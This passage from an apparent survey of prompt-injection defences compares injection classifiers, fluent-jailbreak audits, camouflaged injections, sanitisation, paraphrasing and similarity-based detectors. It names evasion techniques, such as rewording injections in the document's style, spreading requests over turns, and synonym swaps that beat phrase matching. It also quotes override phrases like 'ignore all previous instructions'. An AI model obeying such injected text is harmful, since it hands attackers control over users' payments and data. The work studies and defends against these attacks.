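A classifier learns from passages labelled harmless or hostile. Meta's PromptGuard 2, PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector all use DeBERTa, a family of small language models that label a passage instead of writing text. Developers train the model to give hostile passages a high probability of being malicious. Whoever installs the filter decides how high this score must be to trigger a block.

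In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) trained the PromptGuard 2 classifier on ordinary web text, user prompts, known injections and jailbreaks, and attacks that Meta generated or collected while testing earlier versions. They also changed the training loss to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. The larger version has 86 million parameters and takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU. The smaller version has 22 million parameters and takes about 19 milliseconds.

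The new loss and data mattered most at the low false-alarm rates that a working product needs. On Meta's private English test, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks and its predecessor caught 21.2%, even though both models ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt about 98% of the time. The older model evidently gave a few harmless prompts very high scores, so keeping false alarms at 1% required a threshold that most attacks fell below.

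Meta also narrowed the classifier's scope. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a first version with a separate label for instructions hidden in third-party content. Chennabasappa and colleagues dropped this broader aim because it caused too many false alarms when the classifier had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose. PromptGuard 2 concentrates on explicit techniques, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. This is sensible, but it leaves out most reworded injections by design.

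On AgentDojo, PromptGuard 2 reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5% and utility from 47.7% to 47.0%. Chennabasappa and colleagues calculated these figures by scanning recordings of ten models rather than running agents with the filter in place. They counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it anywhere in the recording. All the attacks used one conspicuous template, and the researchers warn that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

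*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), which introduced PIGuard under its original name, focused on false alarms. Li and Liu found that classifiers often reacted to single words. For example, ProtectAI's model flagged a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, apparently because of the word "ignore". To measure the problem, they built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three words common in attacks.

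They first trained their own classifier on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from public datasets. They then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, added these to the data and retrained the model from scratch.

| Classifier | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless text passed | Harmless text with trigger words passed |
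|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, first version | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% |

PIGuard nearly matched GPT-4o and took 15 milliseconds per text, compared with almost eight seconds for GPT-4o. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reports a similar lead over earlier classifiers. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the harmless sentences in both NotInject and the extra training data, apparently from the same prompt, so the last column probably overstates PIGuard's performance. The comparison with ProtectAI is also hard to interpret, because ProtectAI has not disclosed its training data. The third column is more worrying for an agent, because PIGuard wrongly flagged about one ordinary text in seven.

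### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

Many input-side defences rely on an attack looking strange, or on its harmful part sitting in a fragment that can be damaged or removed. A fluent paraphrase of a harmful request has neither property, because its perplexity is ordinary and the harm is in the meaning of the whole request.

Pratap and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions fail. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-plays, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A classifier judged whether each response complied, and people checked some of its decisions. The audit has 13,800 records across all settings, including a separate test of longer conversations. It tested chat models on reworded harmful requests, not agents calling tools or instructions planted in documents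 by third parties. The prompts were fixed in advance.

| Defence | What it does to the prompt | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 13.3% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 11.5% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what remains | 13.2% |
| SmoothLLM | Alters random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | 15.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens in seven copies, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote | 10.7% |
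| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven ways and takes a vote | 16.0% |

Across 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds, the perplexity test flagged none of the 3,000 records, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks. Erase-and-Check had an attack success rate of 13.16% whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and for every prompt the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe. This is clear evidence that the prompts contained no fragment to remove.

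Small differences in the table mean little. Gemma 4 complied with none of the attacks when undefended and with 5% under the perplexity filter, although a filter that flags no prompts can't make a model less safe. Pratap and colleagues also stress that SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's ASR from 24% to 38%, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. With 30 model-defence pairs, we should expect one such result. The largest improvement is more convincing, with Self-Denoised Smoothing cutting Granite 4.1's ASR from 56% to 28%.

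Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of filter. But when the attacker spread a harmful request over four turns, DeepSeek-R1, one of those four models, complied in 75.7% of conversations. A monitor that read the conversation after each turn flagged only 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks across the six models, along with 523 of the 3,474 other conversations. Pratap and colleagues count these 523 as false alarms, though at least some were probably failed attacks that a monitor ought to flag. The team also chose the monitor's stopping rule, because its developers had not specified one.

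Unlike these jailbreaks, an injection in an email is only a fragment of the text, so a filter that finds the hostile sentence can remove it and leave a clean email.

### Injections that imitate the document

*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) tests whether a detector can still find injected text when it sounds like the document around it. Pai wrote 45 tasks in finance, law and general question answering, each with a document of 200 to 400 words and a false conclusion that the attacker wants the model to reach. The explicit attack orders the model to disregard its instructions and recommend selling a stock. For the camouflaged attack, a language model reads the document and writes a passage in the same professional style, claiming that rising costs make selling the appropriate recommendation.

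Pai's detector was a language model prompted with three explicit injections and two clean documents as examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 93.8% of explicit injections but only 9.7% of camouflaged ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it caught 100% of explicit injections and 55.6% of camouflaged ones. The difference, which he calls the camouflage detection gap, is 84 percentage points for Llama and 44 for Gemini.

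Llama Guard 3, a trained safety classifier, caught 11.1% of the explicit injections and none of the camouflaged ones. It is designed to detect harmful subjects such as violence and hate speech, which don't include bad stock recommendations. Pai also had to test it on stand-ins for the camouflaged passages because he hadn't saved the originals. The few-shot detectors are better evidence of camouflage's effect, since they clearly could recognise explicit injections. Pai did not test PromptGuard 2, PIGuard or ProtectAI's model, so their camouflage gaps remain unknown.

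An injection that escapes detection still has to fool the agent. Without a detector, camouflaged injections succeeded less often than explicit ones on Llama (11.8% versus 18.9%) but more often on Gemini (65.9% versus 55.4%). If detection and success were independent, camouflage would raise the share of attacks that both escape the detector and succeed from about 1% to 11% on Llama, and from zero to 29% on Gemini. So camouflage probably helps an attacker considerably when a detector is present, even on a model where it makes the injection itself less effective.

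The models in these tests had no tools, and an attack succeeded if it led to a wrong conclusion in the written response. The camouflaged passages, like the false bill that worked against CounterSteer, contain little that a classifier trained to detect commands could flag.

### When attacks are rare

Even a filter that detects most attacks will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tool results are hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile results and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (all assumed figures). It catches 9 attacks and flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless results, so only 9 of its 109 alarms are real. In general, if $p$ is the share of hostile results, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

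$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f(1-p)}$$

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about one in 1,100.

If an agent reads 20 clean results per task, the same 1% false-alarm rate interrupts 18% of its tasks ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). The table repeats the calculation for a stricter threshold, with assumed rates, and for ten attacks camouflaged as well as Pai's were against the Llama detector.

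| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Clean tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 18% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% | 2% |
| 9.7% | 1% | 1 | 100 | 1% | 18% |

Long documents make false alarms more likely. PromptGuard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts and scanning each segment. If each segment of a ten-segment contract independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%.

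The calculation depends on the false-alarm rate, which varies greatly with the text. At PIGuard's 14.3% rate on Li and Liu's ordinary harmless texts, 95% of clean tasks with 20 results would trigger at least one false alarm. But when He and colleagues installed PIGuard on AgentDojo, clean utility did not fall, so the benchmark's simulated emails and bank records must rarely have caused damaging false alarms. A company can find out its own rate only by running the filter on its own documents.

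### Retraining, higher thresholds and flags

Defenders of filters reply that a classifier that misses camouflaged injections should be trained on some. Pai tried a small version of this by adding one camouflaged example from each of the three fields to the detector's prompt. Gemini's detection rate rose from 54.8% to 90.4%, but Llama's rose only from 11.1% to 19.4%. Pai does not report how often either detector then flagged clean documents. A detector that flags injections written as an analyst's opinion in a financial report may also flag genuine opinions.

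In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a classifier on attacks and harmless texts that they generated to fit the context of a particular application. It missed far fewer attacks and raised far fewer false alarms on their own test data, and they report that the improvement carried over to outside benchmarks. Li and Liu's experiments also suggest that harmless examples are as important as attacks. Adding injections in underrepresented formats raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of trigger-word sentences that passed fell from 75.2% to 64.3%. Adding the 1,000 harmless sentences raised the pass rate to 87.3% without reducing detection.

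Retraining helps a classifier detect the kinds of rewording that its developers have thought of. Meta acknowledged in its documentation for the first Prompt Guard that the model was not immune to adaptive attacks.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms. *PIGuard onnx*, a converted version of the classifier, comes with advice to block only at scores of 0.9 or higher because the default of 0.5 stops too much harmless text. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a version of Meta's model retrained for retrieved documents, uses a threshold of 0.9808, chosen to keep false alarms at or below 2% on development data. Even a 2% rate would interrupt a third of clean tasks with 20 documents each. A higher threshold can also let more attacks through. Lowering it would recover few of the camouflaged attacks, since Pai's Llama detector labelled 118 of the 122 it missed as clean with high confidence.

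The remaining option is to flag suspicious text for a person instead of blocking it. In its *Model Card* for Prompt Guard, Meta suggests using the scores to decide which inputs people should label first, which also produces training data for the next version. In the base-rate example, a reviewer who reads the 109 flagged results instead of all 10,000 still finds nine of the ten attacks, and a false alarm takes a minute to read instead of making the task fail. But the agent must either wait for the reviewer or carry on, and if it carries on, the payment may go through before anyone opens the email. The reviewer also sees only what the filter flags, so with camouflaged injections and a 9.7% detection rate, she would miss about nine of the ten attacks.

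## Removing or rewriting instructions in incoming text

Suppose the email with the woman's electricity bill also contains a stranger's instruction to pay him. A filter that blocks the email prevents the theft but also stops the assistant from paying the bill. Sanitisation removes or neutralises the instruction and passes on the rest of the email, so the assistant can still pay the bill.

In *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o completed 69.1% of clean AgentDojo tasks without a defence, but 7.2% with an unusually sensitive detector that stopped the agent at any suspected injection. False alarms tend to do less harm with sanitisation, because they remove a few words instead of ending the task.

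### Marking outside text

The mildest method, spotlighting, leaves the text unchanged. The software puts markers around any text from outside and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. Das and colleagues cite the original tests by Hines and colleagues, in which spotlighting cut the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2%.

Later tests on AgentDojo, with simple markers, were much less favourable. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that spotlighting lowered GPT-4o's ASR only from 57.7% to 41.7%. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) reports a drop from 29.8% to 25.1% on Qwen3-32B and from 22.2% to 13.2% on Llama-3.1-70B. The agent still reads the hostile sentence in full, so the protection depends entirely on how reliably the model ignores instructions in marked text.

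### Deleting words addressed to an AI

CommandSans applies the old computer security rule that data should not contain instructions for the machine to run. It deletes every instruction addressed to an AI without classifying it as malicious or harmless, because that depends on context. It leaves requests to human readers in place.

CommandSans uses a small language model to identify which tokens belong to instructions directed at an AI, then deletes those tokens. Das and colleagues trained the model on 4,000 samples from two public datasets, neither of which is a collection of attacks, after having GPT-4 mark the AI-directed instructions in them. A second version, CommandSans*, was also trained on 5,431 synthetic tool results with known attacks inserted, and on text with random characters and HTML tags added.

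On AgentDojo, the first version lowered GPT-4o's ASR from 34.7% to 5.8%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The second version also cut ASR from 16.0% to 0.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 5.0% to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Clean utility fell by four to five points on those two models and rose by eight points on GPT-4o, but that rise is only eight tasks out of 97 and may be chance.

Das and colleagues also trained a similar model to delete only malicious injections, and it left GPT-4o's attack success rate at 21.9%. This supports their decision to target all instructions addressed to an AI, though the two models also had different training data.

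Some failures don't show in the averages. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, GPT-4o's ASR was 11.4% both with and without CommandSans*, while utility under attack fell from 64.3% to 46.4% with it. On BIPIA, a benchmark with injections hidden in several kinds of document, the first version cut ASR from 68.5% to 5.5% for questions about emails but only from 35.5% to 35.0% for questions about code. It deleted the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

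Experts then tried to get past the first version in a simulated email assistant. They had the source code and could see which parts of their emails CommandSans deleted. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% without the defence. Most of the successful attacks broke up key words with punctuation, and the retrained CommandSans* stopped them. One of the 360 submissions, which presented its demand as a third party's compliance rule, still worked after retraining.

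Distinguishing human from machine readers may leave a larger gap than that result suggests. One training example is an email that asks a man named John to pay the sender, then tells John's email assistant to forward his bank statements. Only the second request is labelled. That makes sense for an assistant that summarises mail, but one that pays John's bills might well act on the first request too. The experts could not test this properly because the user's task was always to summarise emails.

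### Keeping only the data the task needs

Tools often return more than an agent needs. To send an email, an agent needs only an address, but a contacts tool may also return a comments field containing text written by a stranger. Tool-result parsing, a method from Yu and colleagues, extracts the data the agent needs and discards the rest, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

Before a tool call, a language model states what data it expects, in what format, and what values would make sense. After the call, the model extracts only the data that fits. It would take an amount and an account number from the woman's email and leave out the stranger's sentence.

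This doesn't help when the task needs a long passage, such as an email to summarise. In those cases, a second step called CheckTool shows the tool's result to the model and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If it does, something in the text probably triggered the call, so CheckTool returns the text to the model with a request to delete the trigger.

The two steps together stopped nearly every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Against AgentDojo's strongest standard attack, the attack success rate was at most 0.5% on all three models. Clean utility fell from 61.9% to 48.5% on gpt-oss-120b, from 49.5% to 28.9% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 83.5% to 45.4% on Qwen3-32B.

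On Qwen3-32B, much of this loss came from CheckTool, because the model often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and deleted information that the task required. With parsing alone and the full conversation provided to the parser, the model completed 72.2% of clean tasks, and ASR averaged about 0.9% over three attacks. The published average is 0.69%, but it includes runs without an attack. This seems a much better trade-off, at least on this model. The other two models completed fewer tasks when the parser had the full conversation.

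### Checking tool results against the user's task

Bhagwatkar and colleagues place two "firewalls" between the agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to a tool. The Sanitizer is a language model that cleans what the tool returns. It receives the user's task and the tool's result, with a request to remove any injected instructions unrelated to the task, and writes a clean copy in the original format.

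The Sanitizer has an advantage over CommandSans because it can use the user's task. If a user asks an assistant to work through a list of instructions in a document, the Sanitizer can in principle keep the list, whereas CommandSans would delete any item addressed to an AI.

The Sanitizer reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero and raised utility under attack from 50.0% to 69.2%. Utility without an attack fell from 83.0% to 74.1% in the main results, or to 67.7% in the detailed results, where the largest drop was on Slack tasks, from 92.1% to 60.3%.

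Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, of nine user tasks that became less reliable with the Sanitizer, only two had lost necessary content. In the other seven, the agent had the information and still failed. The Minimizer was less useful. By itself it left the attack success rate at 18.2%, and adding it to the Sanitizer lowered clean utility to 58.4% without stopping any more attacks.

### Masking instructions and testing the result

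A model that cleans text can miss an instruction, or obey one that tells it to leave the text alone. *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) adds checks for both failures. Its method, soft instruction control (SIC), first appends a harmless instruction to the tool's result, such as a command to clean the windows. A language model then replaces every instruction with a placeholder, deletes it or rephrases it as a statement.

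If the command about the windows is still there afterwards, the cleaning has failed and the agent halts. Otherwise, a second model call checks for other instructions, and the agent halts if any remain. If none do, the software removes the placeholders and passes the text on.

SIC can rewrite the text several times and check it in smaller pieces, but both options tended to lower the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack. The main tests therefore used one rewriting pass with placeholders and did not split the text. In this setup, SIC stopped every attack from two standard AgentDojo templates on GPT-4o. The agent completed 55.7% of tasks when not under attack and about 51% when under attack.

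The loss of utility looks larger than the minor one Walter and colleagues describe. GPT-4o completed 69.1% of clean tasks without a defence in the CommandSans study, and 79.4% with PromptGuard in SIC's own comparison. Many of SIC's mistakes came from harmless phrases that resemble instructions, such as "Please note that".

Of the three ways to neutralise an instruction, rephrasing was worst for utility and placeholders were best. Some rephrased sentences still looked like instructions, so the agent halted, while others made the user's task unclear. When SIC changed "Please pay the amount" to "Payment can be made", some models failed to pay.

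### What near-perfect scores mean

The table compares the methods on AgentDojo. All the results come from one family of attacks, which opens with a conspicuous claim that the message is important. Results before each arrow are without the defence, and results after it are with the defence. Walter and colleagues report their results without the defence only in a chart.

| Method | Model | ASR | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
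|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 41.7% | 83.0% → 71.7% | 50.0% → 55.6% |
| CommandSans* | GPT-4o | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% | 46.9% → 63.8% |
| Parsing with CheckTool | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% | 56.3% → 52.4% |
| Parsing with CheckTool | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% | 66.0% → 47.4% |
| Sanitizer | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 0.0% | 83.0% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 69.2% |
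| SIC | GPT-4o | 0.0% with SIC | 55.7% with SIC | 50.7% with SIC |

The undefended figures for GPT-4o differ by more than 20 points between studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer is a single prompt, not tuned for any model or benchmark, yet it stopped nearly every attack on three of the four benchmarks they used. They argue that these results reflect the benchmarks more than the defence, because the attacks are too easy to spot. In one test, they measured how confident the Sanitizer's model was as it wrote out clean and attacked text. The perplexity of its output was almost identical (1.221 and 1.215), so the model apparently had no difficulty with the injections.

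They also found faults in the scoring. Some AgentDojo injections overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. One Slack task counts as failed if the agent sends the right message and then a second one. After they corrected such faults, GPT-4o's utility under one attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2% with no defence.

The problem was worse in Agent Security Bench, which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure utility.

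The argument is persuasive, partly because it undercuts their own main result. They also built a stronger attack, whose last stage adapts to the defence, and it raised the Sanitizer's ASR on the Slack tasks from zero to 30%. The other defences in the table were tested against the same conspicuous template, so their low ASRs should be treated with the same caution.

### Paraphrasing whole documents

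Defensive paraphrasing changes the incoming text the most. A language model rewrites the whole document in neutral language, and the agent receives only the new version. The method doesn't require detecting the injection first, which makes it attractive against text that detectors miss.

In June 2026, Pai's *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* tested paraphrasing against the camouflaged passages that had escaped his detectors. He reused his 45 tasks in finance, law and general question answering. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the documents for three agents, which were Haiku itself, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. He compared paraphrasing with spotlighting, "sandwiching" (repeating the user's task after the document), two combinations of these methods, and blocking by Llama Guard 4.

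The test had 3,510 trials. Each model faced 90 explicit and 90 camouflaged injections under every condition except Llama Guard 4, where it faced 45 of each. The ASR figures in the table cover only camouflaged injections, while the utility figures cover both kinds.

| Defence | ASR, Haiku | ASR, Llama | ASR, Gemini | Utility, Haiku | Utility, Llama | Utility, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
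| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% | 94.4% | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 96.1% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 95.6% | 75.6% | 73.3% |
| Spotlighting and sandwiching | 4.4% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 94.4% | 76.7% | 78.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 97.2% | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrasing and spotlighting | 3.3% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 91.1% | 85.6% | 73.9% |
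| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% | 77.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% |

Paraphrasing cut the attack success rate (ASR) on all three models, whereas spotlighting helped only Haiku. Paraphrasing also worked against explicit injections, lowering ASR from 38.9% to zero on Gemini and from 21.1% to 3.3% on Llama. Llama's utility rose mainly because it stopped refusing tasks. Refusals accounted for 39 of its 45 failures without a defence and none of its failures with paraphrasing.

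The evidence is strongest for Gemini, where successful attacks fell from 19 to 3 in 90 trials. They fell from 13 to 4 for Haiku and from 20 to 9 for Llama. Pai reports p-values of about 0.04 for these last two results, which would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made. He also ran each task twice per condition with different injections, so the 90 trials are not fully independent. The improvement across all three models is more convincing than any one of these results.

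After paraphrasing, ASR on Llama was still 13.3% for general tasks, the same as for finance, although Pai writes that paraphrasing brought it close to zero for legal and general tasks on every model. Each of these figures is based on 30 trials.

The comparison with Llama Guard 4 does not show that paraphrasing beats filtering, because Llama Guard 4, like the version in his earlier test, is a general safety classifier. A classifier trained on injections would be a fairer test of filtering. The sole author constructed all the documents, and real reports are longer and mix opinion with fact more thoroughly. Claude Haiku, which had also written the paraphrases, judged whether each attack had succeeded, with a keyword check but no human review. Every trial contained an injection, so the experiment does not measure how much paraphrasing reduces utility on clean documents.

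It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from paraphrasing itself. Haiku was the most resistant of the three agents and never obeyed an explicit injection, so it may have left out suspicious passages as it rewrote. Pai argues against a similar explanation, that a more capable model was just helping weaker agents, because Haiku's own ASR fell by more than Llama's. Haiku's fall was larger in relative terms, but Llama's was larger in percentage points. Testing several paraphrasing models would help settle this, but Pai leaves that to future work.

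The agents again had no tools to call. The nearest AgentDojo evidence comes from SIC's rephrasing option, which stopped the attacks but preserved less utility than placeholders did.

### When the hostile text is a claim

In one of Pai's tasks, the agent must classify a fund's risk as high, medium or low. The document puts the risk at medium-high and mentions concentrated positions and unhedged geopolitical risks. The attacker adds a passage in which an analyst claims that this label is too conservative and the actual risk is low. Without a defence, Gemini classified the fund as low-risk and repeated the analyst's reasoning. After paraphrasing, it chose medium-high and cited the concentrated positions and geopolitical risks.

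Pai's explanation is that paraphrasing removed the authoritative phrasing and kept the facts. But the passage makes a false claim rather than giving the agent an instruction, and a faithful paraphrase would still say that an analyst considers the risk low. The paraphrase may have made this claim sound like one opinion among others, or left it out. The published example shows the agent's two answers but not the rewritten document, so we can't tell which.

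Dropping the claim would have been right here, but a paraphraser that drops such claims would also drop an honest analyst's dissent. If the paraphrase only made the claim less forceful, the defence worked because the original document contained better evidence for the agent to weigh against it, which other documents may lack. For example, an attacker might change only the account number on the woman's bill, the kind of attack that often got past CounterSteer. A paraphrase that keeps the facts will keep the false number, and nothing else in the email contradicts it.

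Removal methods have the same problem, because a false account number isn't an instruction. CommandSans would find nothing addressed to an AI, and SIC would find no command to mask. The Sanitizer looks for content that diverts the agent from the user's task, but the task requires an account number.

Tool-result parsing checks the data, but it can still let through a false account number that has the right format. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with an example in which a user asks the agent to send a payment to "Doctor John" and the agent finds a note with a false email address for him. The parser extracts that address, and the payment goes to the attacker. AgentDojo mostly tests whether an agent takes an action it shouldn't, so the low ASRs in these studies give little indication of whether an agent takes the right action with a false value.

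Some texts imply an action without ordering it, which places them between a plain command and a plain false claim. Walter and colleagues found system notices, task descriptions and reports of a fault that seemed to need fixing among the attacks that got past SIC. Pai classified 91 of 141 successful attacks in his test as cases where the agent's output had the same structure as a legitimate conclusion. He calls this the fundamental limit of defences that work on the input.

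### Costs and lost detail

Most of these methods add at least one language-model call for each tool result. Pai estimates that paraphrasing a document with a model like Haiku takes one to two seconds and costs between $0.001 and $0.003. At that rate, an AgentDojo task with 18 tool calls would take 18 to 36 seconds longer and cost two to five cents more. SIC in its default form needs two calls per result. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the Sanitizer required 2.67 times as many output tokens as an agent without a defence, presumably because it writes out every tool result again. CommandSans needs less computation because its small model only labels tokens.

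Losing detail may be a bigger problem than the financial cost. The paraphraser has to copy every date, amount and account number exactly, and the precise wording of a contract or a piece of code can be essential. Pai's tasks mostly involved making a judgement or writing a summary, so they hardly tested this. Parsing carries a different risk, because the model has to specify what information to extract before it receives the result. If it requests only the amount and account number from a bill, it may miss a discount for early payment.

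### Attacks on the cleaning model

A language model used to remove instructions from hostile text may follow them instead. Das and colleagues showed this with the GPT-4 prompt they had used to label their training data. When an email included an instruction for the labeller to skip a certain passage, GPT-4 returned the email unchanged, including the hostile instructions. For this reason, they trained a small model that can label text but cannot follow instructions.

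The Sanitizer and the paraphraser do have that ability. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) write that paraphrasing models often carry out the injected task while rewriting. A cleaning model usually has no tools, so it can't make the payment itself. But the agent reads the model's output, and a developer who assumes that cleaned text is safe may drop other precautions.

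Datta and colleagues propose SONAR, which works on whole sentences and, like CommandSans, generates no text. It uses a model trained to predict whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is unrelated to another. SONAR compares each sentence in a document with the user's instruction and with its neighbours, deletes those that conflict with the instruction, and then deletes nearby sentences closely linked to them. An attacker can still try to trick the model into mis-scoring a sentence, but can't make it carry out an instruction. A false account number would probably pass this check too, because a sentence about where to send the money fits a request to pay the bill.

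## Recognising an attack as a paraphrase of a known one

Attackers can easily reword an attack, but inventing a new one is harder. Someone who discovers that an assistant obeys emails disguised as compliance notices will send more of them in different words, and so will others who hear of the trick. Paraphrase detection takes advantage of this reuse by treating an incoming text as suspicious if it means nearly the same thing as a recorded attack, even when the wording is different.

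*Maatphor* (2023) describes a tool in which a language model writes variants of a known injection, all with the same goal, and uses the results of each attempt to improve the next. Starting from an injection that never worked, the tool consistently found, within 40 rounds, variants that worked at least 60% of the time. A defender who compares meanings might need to record only the original injection, rather than every variant as blocking exact strings would require.

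A trained classifier also generalises from past attacks, but developers have to retrain it to cover a new one. With paraphrase detection, they only have to add the new attack to a library of known ones. An investigator can also look up the closest entry to see which known attack an input resembles.

### Searching a library of attacks

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The developer collects attacks from public datasets and security tests, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector. When a new input $x$ arrives, the software embeds it with the same model and compares it with every attack $a_i$ in the library. It flags the input if

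$$\max_i\; \cos\big(E(x), E(a_i)\big) > \tau$$

where $E$ is the embedding model and $\tau$ a threshold that the developer chooses.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares the input with the average vector of known unsafe prompts instead of with each prompt. At this stage, a higher score makes the software choose a stricter system prompt rather than block the input, so a mistake does less harm. The drawback is that an input can be very close to one unusual attack but far from the average.

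In this invented example, a detector flags any input whose similarity to a known attack exceeds 0.65. Its library contains an injection that tells an assistant to ignore its instructions and send the user's passwords to an outside address. An attacker rewords it as a note from the audit team, saying that the credentials on file go to the review mailbox each quarter. The reworded version scores 0.62 against the library entry, so the detector misses it. An honest user asks, "How do I stop an email from making my assistant ignore its instructions and send out my passwords?" This question scores 0.71, so the detector flags it.

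Changing the threshold can't make the detector flag the attack but not the question, because the question has the higher score. At 0.60 it flags both, and at 0.75 it flags neither.

The question scores higher because cosine similarity measures everything the vectors encode, including the topic. Suppose an embedding model kept topic and intent in separate entries of each vector. For a library entry $u$ and an input $v$, both of length 1, the similarity would be the sum of two parts:

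$$\cos(u,v) = u_{\text{topic}} \cdot v_{\text{topic}} + u_{\text{intent}} \cdot v_{\text{intent}}$$

The honest question's similarity score might include 0.68 from the topic and 0.03 from the intent, while the reworded attack's includes 0.34 and 0.28. A detector that used only the intent part would classify both correctly. Real embeddings don't separate topic from intent so neatly, so the developer can't just drop the topic part.

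To detect intent, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds a score for structural signs of an attack, such as attempts to override earlier instructions, redefine the model's role or imitate a privileged source. This would help with the honest question, which mentions an override without attempting one, if the rules can distinguish the two. It would do little about the audit note, which contains none of these signs.

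### Matching word by word

Comparing words instead of vectors makes it easier to see how a paraphrase escapes detection. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, borrows an algorithm that biologists use to find related stretches of DNA or protein. The algorithm aligns an input with 187 known attack phrases and finds the best-matching stretch. An identical word adds 3 points and a listed synonym adds 2, while an unrelated word or a gap subtracts 1.

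A perfect copy of the four-word phrase "ignore all previous instructions" scores 12. If an attacker replaces every word with a listed synonym, the score is 8, or 0.67 of the maximum, which would still exceed the detector's threshold of 0.6 if the software divides by the score of a perfect copy. But if the synonym for one of the two middle words is missing from the list, the score drops to 5, or 0.42, and the detector misses the attack.

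On a public set of 60 attacks, many of them paraphrased, a collection of fixed patterns caught one. Adding the alignment method raised this to 14, with no false alarms on 56 harmless texts. On NotInject's 339 harmless sentences with trigger words, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. Requests to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration were one source of false alarms.

Munirathinam then rewrote 20 attacks using only synonyms missing from the list, so that "reveal your system prompt" became "recite your operational briefing". Detection fell from 19 of 20 to none. An embedding model would probably detect more of these, since it has no fixed list of synonyms, but an attacker who can query the model can search for wordings whose embeddings are far from those in the library.

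The same paper tests the detector on the wording of AgentDojo's tasks, without running an agent. With the alignment method, the detector caught 18 of 35 attacker goals instead of 17, and wrongly flagged 14 of 97 user tasks instead of 11. The attacker goals tend to be plain requests, such as booking a particular hotel, so a library of override commands contains nothing similar to them.

### GuardrailAgent under paraphrase

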